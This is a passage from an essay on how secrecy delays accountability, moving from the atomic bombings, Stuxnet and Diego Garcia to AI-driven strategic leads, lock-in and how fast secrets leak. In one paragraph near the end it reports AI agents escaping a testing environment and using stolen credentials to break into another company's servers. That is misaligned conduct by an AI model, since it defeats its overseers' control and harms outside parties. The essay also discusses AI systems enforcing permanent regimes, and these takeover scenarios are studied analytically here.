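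U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025) now sets the payment at $100,000. A person qualifies under the Trinity provision if they spent at least a year in New Mexico between 24 September 1944 and 6 November 1962 and later developed leukaemia or another listed cancer, such as thyroid, breast or lung cancer. Silversmith notes that claimants don't have to prove radiation caused the illness, which hardly anyone could do for a single case of cancer. Families can claim for relatives who have died. The extended law also covers people who lived near Manhattan Project waste, generally at lower rates.

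By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had awarded more than $1 billion under the revived law and approved over 14,000 of some 67,000 claims. The money helps people with large medical bills. But a New Mexican who was 20 at the time of the test would have been 100 when the law changed, so in many cases the money can go only to the children of those exposed. New Mexicans also had senators who could keep raising the matter in Congress, an advantage no survivor in Hiroshima had.

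### Would wider consultation have mattered?

All of this would matter less to the argument about secrecy if a fully informed public would have made the same choice. Many historians think the United States would have used the bomb in any case. Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that he should use it. Americans had already accepted the fire-bombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which killed roughly as many people as the bomb did in Hiroshima. Since 85 per cent approved of the atomic bombings afterwards, a majority seems unlikely to have opposed them beforehand. Open debate would also have warned Japan, which might have moved prisoners of war into the target cities.

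Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real choice between several kinds of diplomacy and warfare. One alternative was to promise that Japan could keep its emperor, as Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, urged in June. Another was to wait for the Soviet Union to enter the war. Herbert Bix, a biographer of the emperor, doubts that the promise would have led Japan to surrender, and J. Samuel Walker notes that American officials were far from certain that a Soviet attack would be enough.

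The approval rating is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people gave it after Japan had surrendered, when the bombs seemed to have worked, and they hadn't heard about the alternatives. That is a different question from the one someone would have faced in July, which was whether to bomb a city at once or first offer Japan clearer terms.

Waiting would probably have brought useful information. The Americans did not plan to invade until 1 November, nearly three months after Hiroshima, and they expected the Soviet Union to attack Japan in August. A delay of a few weeks would have shown whether that attack was enough to make Japan surrender. But large numbers of people were dying every week in China and elsewhere in Asia because of the war, and the Soviet Union would have used the time to occupy more territory. So even a fully informed person might reasonably have refused to wait.

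Wider consultation therefore seems unlikely to have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, but it had a better chance of preventing the bombing of Nagasaki. Truman may not have understood that a second bomb would follow so soon, and he described the targets in his diary as military. A few sceptical people outside the project could have made sure that he knew what he was approving, and asked why Japan should have only three days to respond. One answer is that some Japanese leaders doubted that the Americans had more than one bomb, and the second proved them wrong. But nobody had to give this answer before the aircraft took off, because the order of 25 July had already authorized the attack.

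### A first use that nobody admitted

The Truman administration announced the atomic bombings, but Stuxnet became public when a security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. The computer program had been damaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, by changing their speed until they broke while showing operators normal readings. By one estimate, it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It was the first known cyberweapon to cause physical destruction on that scale, and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, compared the moment to August 1945.

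In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had created Stuxnet, and that Presidents Bush and Obama had both approved the operation. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. The damage was far easier to reverse than the damage from the 1945 bombings, since Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. Exposing the method was harder to undo, because the code spread to computers around the world and anyone could study it.

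Without an admission, Congress could not openly debate whether the attack had been wise or what rules should govern the next one. The Justice Department prosecuted one official in connection with the story. James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his conversations with reporters. Obama pardoned him three months later.

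## Lasting strategic advantage: two past cases and what AI could change

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some of its officials expected this lead to last decades, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. In the 1960s Britain and the United States secretly acquired a much smaller advantage, an island for a military base, which they still have. The two cases help to show when a strategic advantage becomes irreversible and whether AI could produce such an advantage.

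### The nuclear monopoly

The American figures below come from the government's own declassified records, and the Soviet ones are historians' estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to do much with them. When Truman first received an official count in April 1947, he learned that none of the bombs was assembled. Assembling one took a team of about forty men roughly two days. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during these years, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

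The American government offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it refused to give up the veto. A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

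Baruch asked Stalin to admit inspectors and stop the Soviet bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. A more generous plan might have failed too, because in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

Others considered keeping the monopoly by force. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would allow only firm and trusted allies to have atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them if it started to do so. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

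One objection was that an attack would probably fail. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the air force's planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that even if every bomb hit its target, Soviet industry would lose only 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity. As many as 2.7 million people would die, but the Soviet Union would not surrender for that reason alone, and its army could still overrun much of Europe.

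The other objection was moral. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and in September Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The air force suspended a general who had boasted he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. All of this came after the monopoly had ended. American leaders never had to decide whether to attack while believing that a few dozen bombs could end the Soviet programme with little loss, so nobody knows whether they would have held back.

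Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were copying the American bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, had passed them a detailed description of the plutonium design in June 1945, and their first bomb followed it closely. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved them one or two years. They would have built a bomb without it, because Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked, and an official American report published six days later explained in general terms how the project had made the bomb's materials.

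Groves had tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by buying up the world's best uranium ore, and he thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. But the Soviets found enough ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. In 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. After the Soviet test, the United States still had far more bombs, but it could no longer attack without risking nuclear retaliation against its allies.

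### An island for a base

In 1964 British and American officials began secret talks about a base in the Indian Ocean. They settled on Diego Garcia, the largest of the Chagos Islands, which Britain governed as part of its colony of Mauritius. The colony's leaders came to London in September 1965 to negotiate independence. According to a briefing note for Prime Minister Harold Wilson, the object of his meeting with their premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, was "to frighten him with hope". Ramgoolam was to hope for independence and fear losing it if he refused to give up the islands. He agreed to give them up. In November Britain detached the islands from Mauritius by an order that needed no vote in Parliament.

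The Americans paid part of the cost through a discount on weapons. Britain was buying Polaris missiles for its nuclear submarines and owed the United States a surcharge for research. In 1966 the American government agreed to waive up to £5 million of the surcharge, so it never had to ask Congress for the money. The arrangement stayed secret for nine years. Members of Parliament began to get details in October 1975, although Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, shows the defence secretary, Roy Mason, refusing to give a breakdown. In November a minister confirmed the waiver to the MP Robin Cook, and in Hansard (1976) Mason explains that it covered half the cost of setting up the new territory. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, finished their review in January 1976, but the public could not read it until November 1982, according to the catalogue entry for GAO's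 *Financial and Legal Aspects of the Agreement* (1976).

Britain also removed everyone who lived on the islands. Douet's *Il paradiso può attendere* (2026) puts the number removed between 1968 and 1973 at about 1,500, while ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) says it may have been as high as 2,000. Officials described the islanders as temporary workers to avoid the duties that a colonial power owes to a settled population. An internal legal paper of 1970 had a section headed "Maintaining the fiction".

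When the payment became public in 1975, the base was still small, and either country could have abandoned it without losing much. Instead, the United States began a large expansion in 1980 and planned to spend more than $685 million on it by 1986, according to GAO's *Further Improvements Needed In Navy's Oversight And Management Of Contracting*. About 2,500 people, most of them American, now work there. So late exposure does not explain why the base survived. Few voters in either country had a reason to object to it, and the islanders had almost as little say as the survivors of Hiroshima.

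The islanders at first had more success in court. In 2000 the High Court in London ruled that Britain had banned them from their home unlawfully. Robin Cook, the MP who had asked about Polaris twenty-five years earlier, was now foreign secretary. He accepted the ruling and allowed the islanders to return to the outer islands, though not to Diego Garcia. In 2004, under another foreign secretary, the government restored the ban, again without a vote in Parliament. Britain's highest court upheld the ban in 2008 by three votes to two.

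Mauritius took its sovereignty claim to the United Nations. In February 2019 the International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The opinion was not binding, but it made Britain's legal position hard to defend. Philippe Sands, a lawyer for Mauritius, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the 1965 detachment had been "illegal from the outset". He said Britain therefore had no sovereignty to transfer and could only recognize that the islands already belonged to Mauritius.

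Britain signed a treaty to that effect on 22 May 2025. It gives Mauritius sovereignty over all the islands, while Britain keeps its powers over Diego Garcia (Library of Congress, 2025). Britain would pay Mauritius at least £120 million a year for at least 99 years, and Mauritius could resettle the other islands. The American government welcomed the treaty, but in January 2026 President Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) links his change of mind to quarrels over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let American bombers use Diego Garcia for offensive operations against Iran.

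The British bill to put the treaty into effect ran out of time in May 2026. UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) records that a minister, asked whether the bill would return, said long-term control of Diego Garcia was "the entire basis" of the agreement but did not promise that it would. The defence secretary said in September that Britain could not go ahead without American support. In November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement", according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to 'recast' UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). The prime minister of Mauritius, Navin Ramgoolam, is the son of the man Wilson set out to frighten. He and Burnham agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year.

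A few islanders did not wait and landed on Île du Coin, one of the outer islands. In March 2026 a judge quashed the notices ordering them to leave, according to The Rio Times' *Chagos Court Ruling Due on Islanders' Rights* (2026). The territory's appeal court restored the notices on 12 November. The islanders' leader, Misley Mandarin, plans a further appeal, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos Deal : À l'heure du Final Countdown !* (2026).

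| What the two governments did | What happened later | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hid the American payment | Ministers admitted it in 1975 | Exposed |
| Removed the islanders | Britain paid some compensation and later granted citizenship | Partly repaired, not corrected |
| Detached the islands from Mauritius | Advisory opinion in 2019, treaty in 2025 | Treaty signed but not in force |
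| Built the base | Every later government kept it | Unchanged |

Britain has come closest to correcting its decision where doing so would not harm the base. Even there, it can no longer reverse the decision without the agreement of the ally that benefited from it.

### What makes an advantage last

Taken together, the two cases suggest three conditions for a permanent strategic lead:

- The lead grows faster than rivals can copy it.
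- The holder can stop rivals from catching up.
- The holder's purposes survive changes of personnel.

The nuclear monopoly did not meet the first two conditions. The Soviet Union needed only four years to copy the bomb, and the United States was neither able nor willing to stop it. Diego Garcia met all three, but only in a small way, since a base does not allow its owners to dominate the world. Nobody can copy an island, and neither the islanders nor Mauritius could take it back. Fourteen British prime ministers and eleven American presidents have kept the base without being forced to, because each found it useful.

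The conditions also depend on one another. Fast growth cannot protect a lead forever, because technologies eventually approach physical limits and the follower catches up. To make its lead permanent, the holder must use its fast growth to gain the power to stop others from catching up. It must also keep wanting to use that power, or a later leader may give it up.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the American nuclear monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage, and asked why the United States did not use it to dominate the world. Part of his answer was that human governments are cautious, divided, and unsure whether such an attempt would work. He thought a superintelligent AI system might face fewer of these obstacles.

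### Research that feeds on itself

A lead could grow rapidly if AI speeds up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total intellectual work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. At first this hardly matters, because AI does only a small share of research. Once AI's share rivals that of humans, total research effort starts to grow at closer to the AI rate. Some of that effort goes into improving AI, which speeds up research further. They think this could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

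Faster progress makes a given delay more valuable. Suppose that a leader's capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every D months and that its rival is always L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Case | Doubling time | Rival's delay | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 12 months | 7 months | 1.5 times |
| Ten times faster, same delay | 1.2 months | 7 months | 57 times |
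| Ten times faster, delay ten times shorter | 1.2 months | 0.7 months | 1.5 times |

Much of the disagreement about AI leads comes from the difference between the bottom two rows. If copying still takes seven months when everything else has sped up, a modest lead becomes an enormous one, but if copying speeds up as much as research does, the leader gains nothing from the acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if every process in history had accelerated equally, events would have taken the same course in less time. On that assumption, a tenfold acceleration would have shortened the nuclear monopoly from four years to about five months.

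Copying may well speed up. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers set during training, much faster than anyone could build a reactor. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computers can run their models. A rival that knows a method works can also try to reproduce it, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of a model that reasoned at length before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable one.

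The leads measured so far are short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still only months behind the strongest public ones. So no country or company yet has a lead that is clearly growing beyond the reach of its rivals.

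These figures are limited because they compare only models that outsiders can test. A developer that keeps its best system for its own research, a practice called internal deployment, may be further ahead than outsiders can tell, and its rivals would have less to copy. The figures also come from a period when people still directed most AI research, so they may be a poor guide to a later one in which AI does nearly all of it.

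MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that need little beyond thought and simulation, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time. A chip factory takes years to build, however clever its designers are. The United States knew how to make atomic bombs in 1945 but had only nine a year later. These physical limits slow the leader, but they also slow a rival that has stolen the leader's software and lacks the chips to run it, so a lead in hardware may last longer than a lead in ideas.

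### Stopping rivals

A project with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into a lead in power. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought, lists ways the first project to reach superintelligence might do this. The project could automate almost the whole economy, quickly build its own army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or use sabotage or persuasion to prevent others from developing superintelligence. The note describes this as speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it continues and how concentrated it is.

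*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives a more specific example. Nuclear-armed countries hide some of their missiles in submarines so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. The United States is planning twelve new submarines for this purpose, which are meant to serve for decades. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Detection would then be about fifty years ahead of anything the designers had expected the submarines to face, and the last submarine would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

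Even so, disarming a nuclear power would be extremely hard. Russia has about 1,700 warheads on its deployed missiles and at bomber bases. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave 17, more than the United States had in 1947 and enough to kill millions of people. An attacker would need to find nearly every weapon at once, including missiles on trucks and at sea, without having practised on a real opponent. A threatened country could also prepare to launch at the first warning, which would make a surprise attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely.

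Nuclear weapons are better at preventing conquest than at preventing a rival from becoming richer. If a rival's economy grew tenfold, a country might not launch its weapons in response, even though the rival could eventually use that wealth to build defences against them. Deterrence therefore seems likely to delay a decisive advantage, but it may not prevent one.

Putting a new technology into use also takes time. Many of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that armed forces would struggle more with adopting AI than with obtaining it. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, compared this to putting a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. Nobody they interviewed was confident they could predict the outcome. Slow adoption may matter less to a country that can hand whole tasks to AI systems, but its leaders would first have to trust the systems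 enough to do so.

Rivals may act before the lead is complete. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as strikes on data centres. They think this threat could deter such bids. Forethought mentions that other countries might force a leading country to share its model by threatening war or threatening to cut off parts for chip-making. It thinks an alliance of governments would be harder to stop this way, since the alliance could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside.

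All these responses depend on a rival noticing the lead in time. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to hide how far ahead it is, and it will usually hide this from its own voters as well as from foreign spies. If it succeeds, neither rivals nor voters can object before the lead is complete. But rivals who merely suspect a hidden lead may attack a programme that was never close to dominance.

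### Purposes that outlast people

Every past empire has relied on people who aged, quarrelled and changed their minds. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors soon began releasing prisoners. In 1989 East German border guards opened the crossings in Berlin rather than hold back the crowd. A country with a decisive lead might still lose it if a new generation of leaders no longer wanted to enforce its dominance, or if its soldiers stopped obeying.

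*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) explains how AI could remove this weakness. A regime's founders would train AI systems to pursue a chosen set of purposes and store many identical copies in different places. If one copy was damaged or began to drift from those purposes, the others could detect this and restore it. If a situation arose that the founders had not foreseen, the institution could start up an original copy and ask it how the purposes applied. The systems would not age, and they would not defect when serving as police, soldiers and officials. The paper concludes that such an institution could probably pursue the same purposes for millions of years, provided that no outside power could overthrow it.

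Their claim is about what is possible, not what is likely. It assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue the purposes they were given, and nobody can yet do this for systems much more capable than people. If the attempt failed, the result might still be permanent, but it would serve purposes that no government had chosen. The founders would also have to want permanence. Most politicians want to win the present argument and have little interest in setting policy for a million years, and people who expect to learn more have a reason to keep their decisions open to change.

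That reason may not be enough when several factions share power and each fears what the others will do later, because permanent rules can then look safer than trusting one another. Forethought would prefer a temporary arrangement with a binding date for renegotiation, like the one the founding countries of the satellite organization Intelsat had in the 1960s. This would keep a lead from becoming permanent, but only if the parties still had enough power to insist on renegotiating when the date arrived.

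### If an autocracy gets there first

The possibility of a permanent lead strengthens Aschenbrenner's argument for speed. If somebody is going to get such a lead, a democracy that waits may leave it to a dictator, whose lead would be harder to reverse. Voters in a democracy could later elect leaders who would share the technology or accept limits on it, while a dictator with an army of loyal machines would face no election and might never need a successor.

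Supporters of preventive war used similar reasoning about Stalin in the 1940s. The United States did not attack, Stalin got the bomb, and the two countries still avoided a nuclear war, although they came close and were lucky. This is a reason not to assume that a rival's progress leaves a country with no choices. It does not fully answer Aschenbrenner, because he fears a lead that nobody could ever end, and Stalin's bomb only ended an American one.

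Preventing an autocracy from gaining a permanent lead is also a smaller task than gaining one. A democracy needs to stay close enough to copy what its rival does, and it needs weapons that can survive a first attack. Aiming only to prevent a lead leaves more for later voters to decide and gives rivals less reason for sabotage. This approach would fail if a lead of a few months became decisive. The short leads of 2026 have given nobody that kind of power, but a country that waited for proof that a short lead could be decisive might get it too late.

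The argument for speed also rests on the assumption that the winner remains a democracy after a small group of its officials has gained control of such a system. Even if it does, voting protects only the people who can vote. At any general election since 1970, British voters could have chosen a government that would let the Chagos islanders go home, but the issue never decided an election.

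## Whether exposure can come before the outcome is settled

A short secret can damage later accountability more than a long one, because accountability depends on people finding out, and acting, before the outcome is settled. The secret payment for Diego Garcia came out after nine years, while the base was still small enough to abandon. The public learned about the atomic bomb within a day of Hiroshima, when it was already too late to prevent the city's destruction.

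### The timing condition

Exposure time runs from a secret act to credible public knowledge of it. Response time runs from that knowledge to effective action by voters, legislators or courts. Completion time runs from the secret act to the point after which nobody can change its outcome. Correction is possible only if

exposure time + response time < completion time

Measuring from the first secret meeting or from the final order doesn't affect whether exposure comes before completion, because moving the starting point changes the time to each by the same amount.

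Exposure before the outcome is settled doesn't guarantee correction, because voters may approve of what they learn or not care about it. But if exposure comes later, even a united and angry public can't change the outcome. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, reports a similar point by the philosopher David Coady, that many plots need only temporary secrecy, so exposing one does not show that it failed. Hagen suggests the propaganda for the Iraq war as an example, since mainstream sources recognized it as propaganda only when it was too late to have much effect.

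The time needed to respond to exposure is easy to underestimate. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the American government, was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later, in June 2015, Congress passed a law to end the programme. That was soon enough, because nothing about the programme prevented a later Congress from stopping it.

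Elections are not much quicker. An American who learns of a secret act at a random moment waits an average of a year for the next congressional election, then another two months for the new members to take office. A court can act within hours, but only if someone can bring a case. In February 2013, four months before the leaks, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the lawyers and human rights groups who had sued could not show that the government was intercepting their communications.

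Officials may also speed up a project once it is no longer secret. If a leak makes a vote against the project likely in three months, the people running it have a reason to finish in two.

### How quickly secrets leak

Estimating how long a secret will take to come out requires guessing how often the people who know it reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate this rate to test whether a very large fraud, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay hidden.

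In a simple version of his model, everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance of revealing it in any year, and one revelation is enough, whether deliberate or accidental. If N people know and each has a yearly chance q, the yearly rate of exposure is N × q. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is

1 − e^(−N × q × t)

where e is about 2.718. Half of such secrets come out within 0.69 / (N × q) years, which is the median exposure time.

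Grimes estimated q from three scandals. The lowest figure came from PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet communications, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 after about six years. Grimes assumed that a secret has at least an even chance of coming out by the time it does. An even chance over six years means a rate of roughly 12 per cent a year. Dividing that rate among the agency's 30,000 staff gives about 4 in a million per person per year.

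The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld treatment from black men with syphilis, gave nearly the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) gave a figure about 60 times higher.

| People who know | Yearly chance that each reveals it | Median exposure time | Chance of exposure within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4 in a million | 6 years | 11% |
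| 300 | 4 in a million | 580 years | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 400 in a million | 3 weeks | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 400 in a million | 6 years | 11% |

The first row only reproduces the PRISM case, which the figure came from. In the second row, if 300 people are as discreet as the NSA's staff, they will almost certainly keep their secret for life, and officials who expect this have little reason to fear later judgement. But if each of the 300 is a hundred times more likely to speak, the secret is no safer than if 30,000 of the NSA's staff shared it.

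Grimes's own formula gives almost the same results for small groups, but slower exposure for very large or talkative ones, because its rate can never exceed one a year. Under his formula, the median in the third row would be about eight months.

The published paper also contained an error, which Grimes (2016) accepted in *Correction*. Its equation multiplied the latest rate by the whole time elapsed, which is wrong when the number of people who know the secret changes over time. As insiders died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out would eventually fall, which is impossible. The examples here keep the number constant, so the error does not affect them.

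In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the handling editor defended the original analysis as conservative. One reader replied that the method might be flawed if a major mathematical error left the conclusion unchanged. Grimes later used the corrected equation in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

### How far to trust the figure

All three secrets Grimes studied came out. Hagen objects that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so an exposure rate estimated only from exposed cases may be too high.

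Another of Hagen's criticisms suggests that Grimes's estimate of each insider's yearly chance of exposing a secret is too low. Grimes counted the whole staff of each agency, although far fewer people knew enough to expose anything. If only 1,000 people could have exposed PRISM, each one's yearly chance of doing so was about 120 in a million, and the median time to exposure for a secret shared by 300 insiders falls from 580 years to 19. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his generous headcounts outweigh the bias, but three very different cases are not enough to establish that. One of them, the Tuskegee study, hardly fits the model's description of a secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

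Grimes's rate of 4 in a million looks too low for very small groups. About nine Americans, including the president, knew at first of Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, and the secret came out after 27 years. At Grimes's rate, the chance of that happening within 27 years was about one in a thousand, and even at a hundred times the rate it was only 9 per cent. Soviet officials also knew, which raises the chance somewhat. This is a single case, and historians can cite it only because somebody eventually talked.

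The assumption of a fixed rate is weak for other reasons. Project leaders choose people partly for their discretion, so the 300 people closest to a secret are probably more discreet than the average member of a staff of 30,000. But each of them also knows more and can prove more.

The rate of leaks also changes with events. Somebody who has kept quiet for years may speak after learning that the work will hurt people, or when they retire and write a memoir. A disclosure can encourage other people to speak, though a prosecution can deter them. Leaks therefore tend to come in clusters, and the average rate is a poor guide to whether one will come in the few months when it would matter.

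Insiders may also reveal a secret to somebody other than the public, as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project did.

The first disclosure does not always end the exposure time, because the public needs credible knowledge. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, sent his superiors hundreds of letters about them between 1992 and 1997, but his superiors ignored the letters. Hagen points out that outsiders often cannot tell how credible a confession is, so even a true one may remain a rumour.

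### What AI changes

Despite these faults, the model helps to show how a change in one quantity affects the others. Combined with the timing condition, it gives the chance that a secret comes out early enough for a response:

1 − e^(−N × q × (C − R))

Here C is the completion time and R is the response time, both in years. If R is as long as C, the chance is zero.

| People who know | Yearly chance each | Completion time | Response time | Chance of exposure in time |
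|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4 in a million | 4 years | 1 year | 30% |
| 30,000 | 4 in a million | 2 years | 1 year | 11% |
| 300 | 4 in a million | 2 years | 1 year | 0.1% |
| 300 | 400 in a million | 2 years | 1 year | 11% |
| 300 | 400 in a million | 2 years | 3 months | 19% |
| 300 | 400 in a million | 1 year | 1 year | 0% |

Halving the completion time from four years to two reduces the chance of exposure in time by more than 60 per cent, because the response still takes a year, which leaves one year for exposure instead of three. If the project takes no longer than the response, exposure cannot come in time, however many people know about the project or however brave they are.

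AI could reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. Grimes concluded that conspiracies which stay secret probably do so by "keeping the number of agents low". In the past, the need to keep numbers low limited what a secret project could attempt. The Manhattan Project, for example, needed thousands of scientists and engineers who understood at least part of the work. AI systems that write code, run experiments and analyse the results could do much of that kind of work under the direction of a few dozen people.

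Some of this is already happening. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's code. Anthropic still employs far more than a few dozen people. Many outsiders can also see the chips, buildings and electricity that a large AI project needs, although an electrician who wires a data centre doesn't need to know what the computers will do.

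AI could also shorten the completion time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, it would double in the 115 days between the start of the Iran war and the second chamber's vote to end it, and grow about a hundredfold in the two years Congress took to stop the collection of phone records.

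The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A model that can do longer tasks in tests will not necessarily finish a real project sooner. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than the tests. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

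More direct evidence about AI research comes from an investigation METR carried out at Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI doing part of the research. If a whole project sped up this much, it would take two years instead of four, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table. A project that depends on building factories or weapons would speed up less.

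Using unreleased models inside a company may slow exposure. When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper point out that a model kept inside the company produces none of this information. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who looked only at public models in late 2026 could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration was clear only when unreleased models were included.

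Outsiders learn late even when a company cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double.

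AI may also make true leaks harder to believe. Almost anyone can now produce a convincing fake memo or recording, so officials can more easily dismiss a real one.

### How AI could speed up exposure

AI can make some secrets harder to keep. Two people can agree on something in a corridor and leave no trace, but developers usually log an AI system's instructions and actions so that they can find faults. One insider could copy these logs to show what a project had done and who had ordered it. Such evidence would make a leak more credible and perhaps tempt more people to leak. But the people running the project also control the logs, and they can limit who sees them or destroy them, as the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes.

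AI can also help journalists analyse a leak. In 2015 a source gave reporters the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents about offshore companies, and more than 370 journalists spent about a year on them before publishing. AI could now do much of the initial reading in days. Saving most of a year would matter a great deal if the outcome was going to be settled within two years. But faster reading helps only after somebody has leaked, and in a small project the leak may take far longer to come than the analysis takes to do. Legislators could use the same tools, although they spend much of their response time on hearings, negotiations and votes.

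AI systems sometimes expose a developer's work by accident. Chan (2026) recalls in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that in July OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An intrusion like this leaves evidence with an outside victim, who has no duty to keep the developer's secrets.

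A company whose competitors are doing similar work cannot count on being the only one to know something for long, because they may make the same discovery independently. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

When a second group discovers a secret independently, more people could reveal it, but the public may still not find out because both groups may have reasons to keep quiet. If a second group of 300 people learned the secret in the third row of the table, the chance of exposure in time would still be only about 0.2 per cent.

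### What the public could see in 2026

The cryptography announcement is a useful case because the companies had good reasons for secrecy. If they had published their methods at once, criminals and foreign governments could have used them before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. The companies told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and urged everyone to move to newer standards without these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

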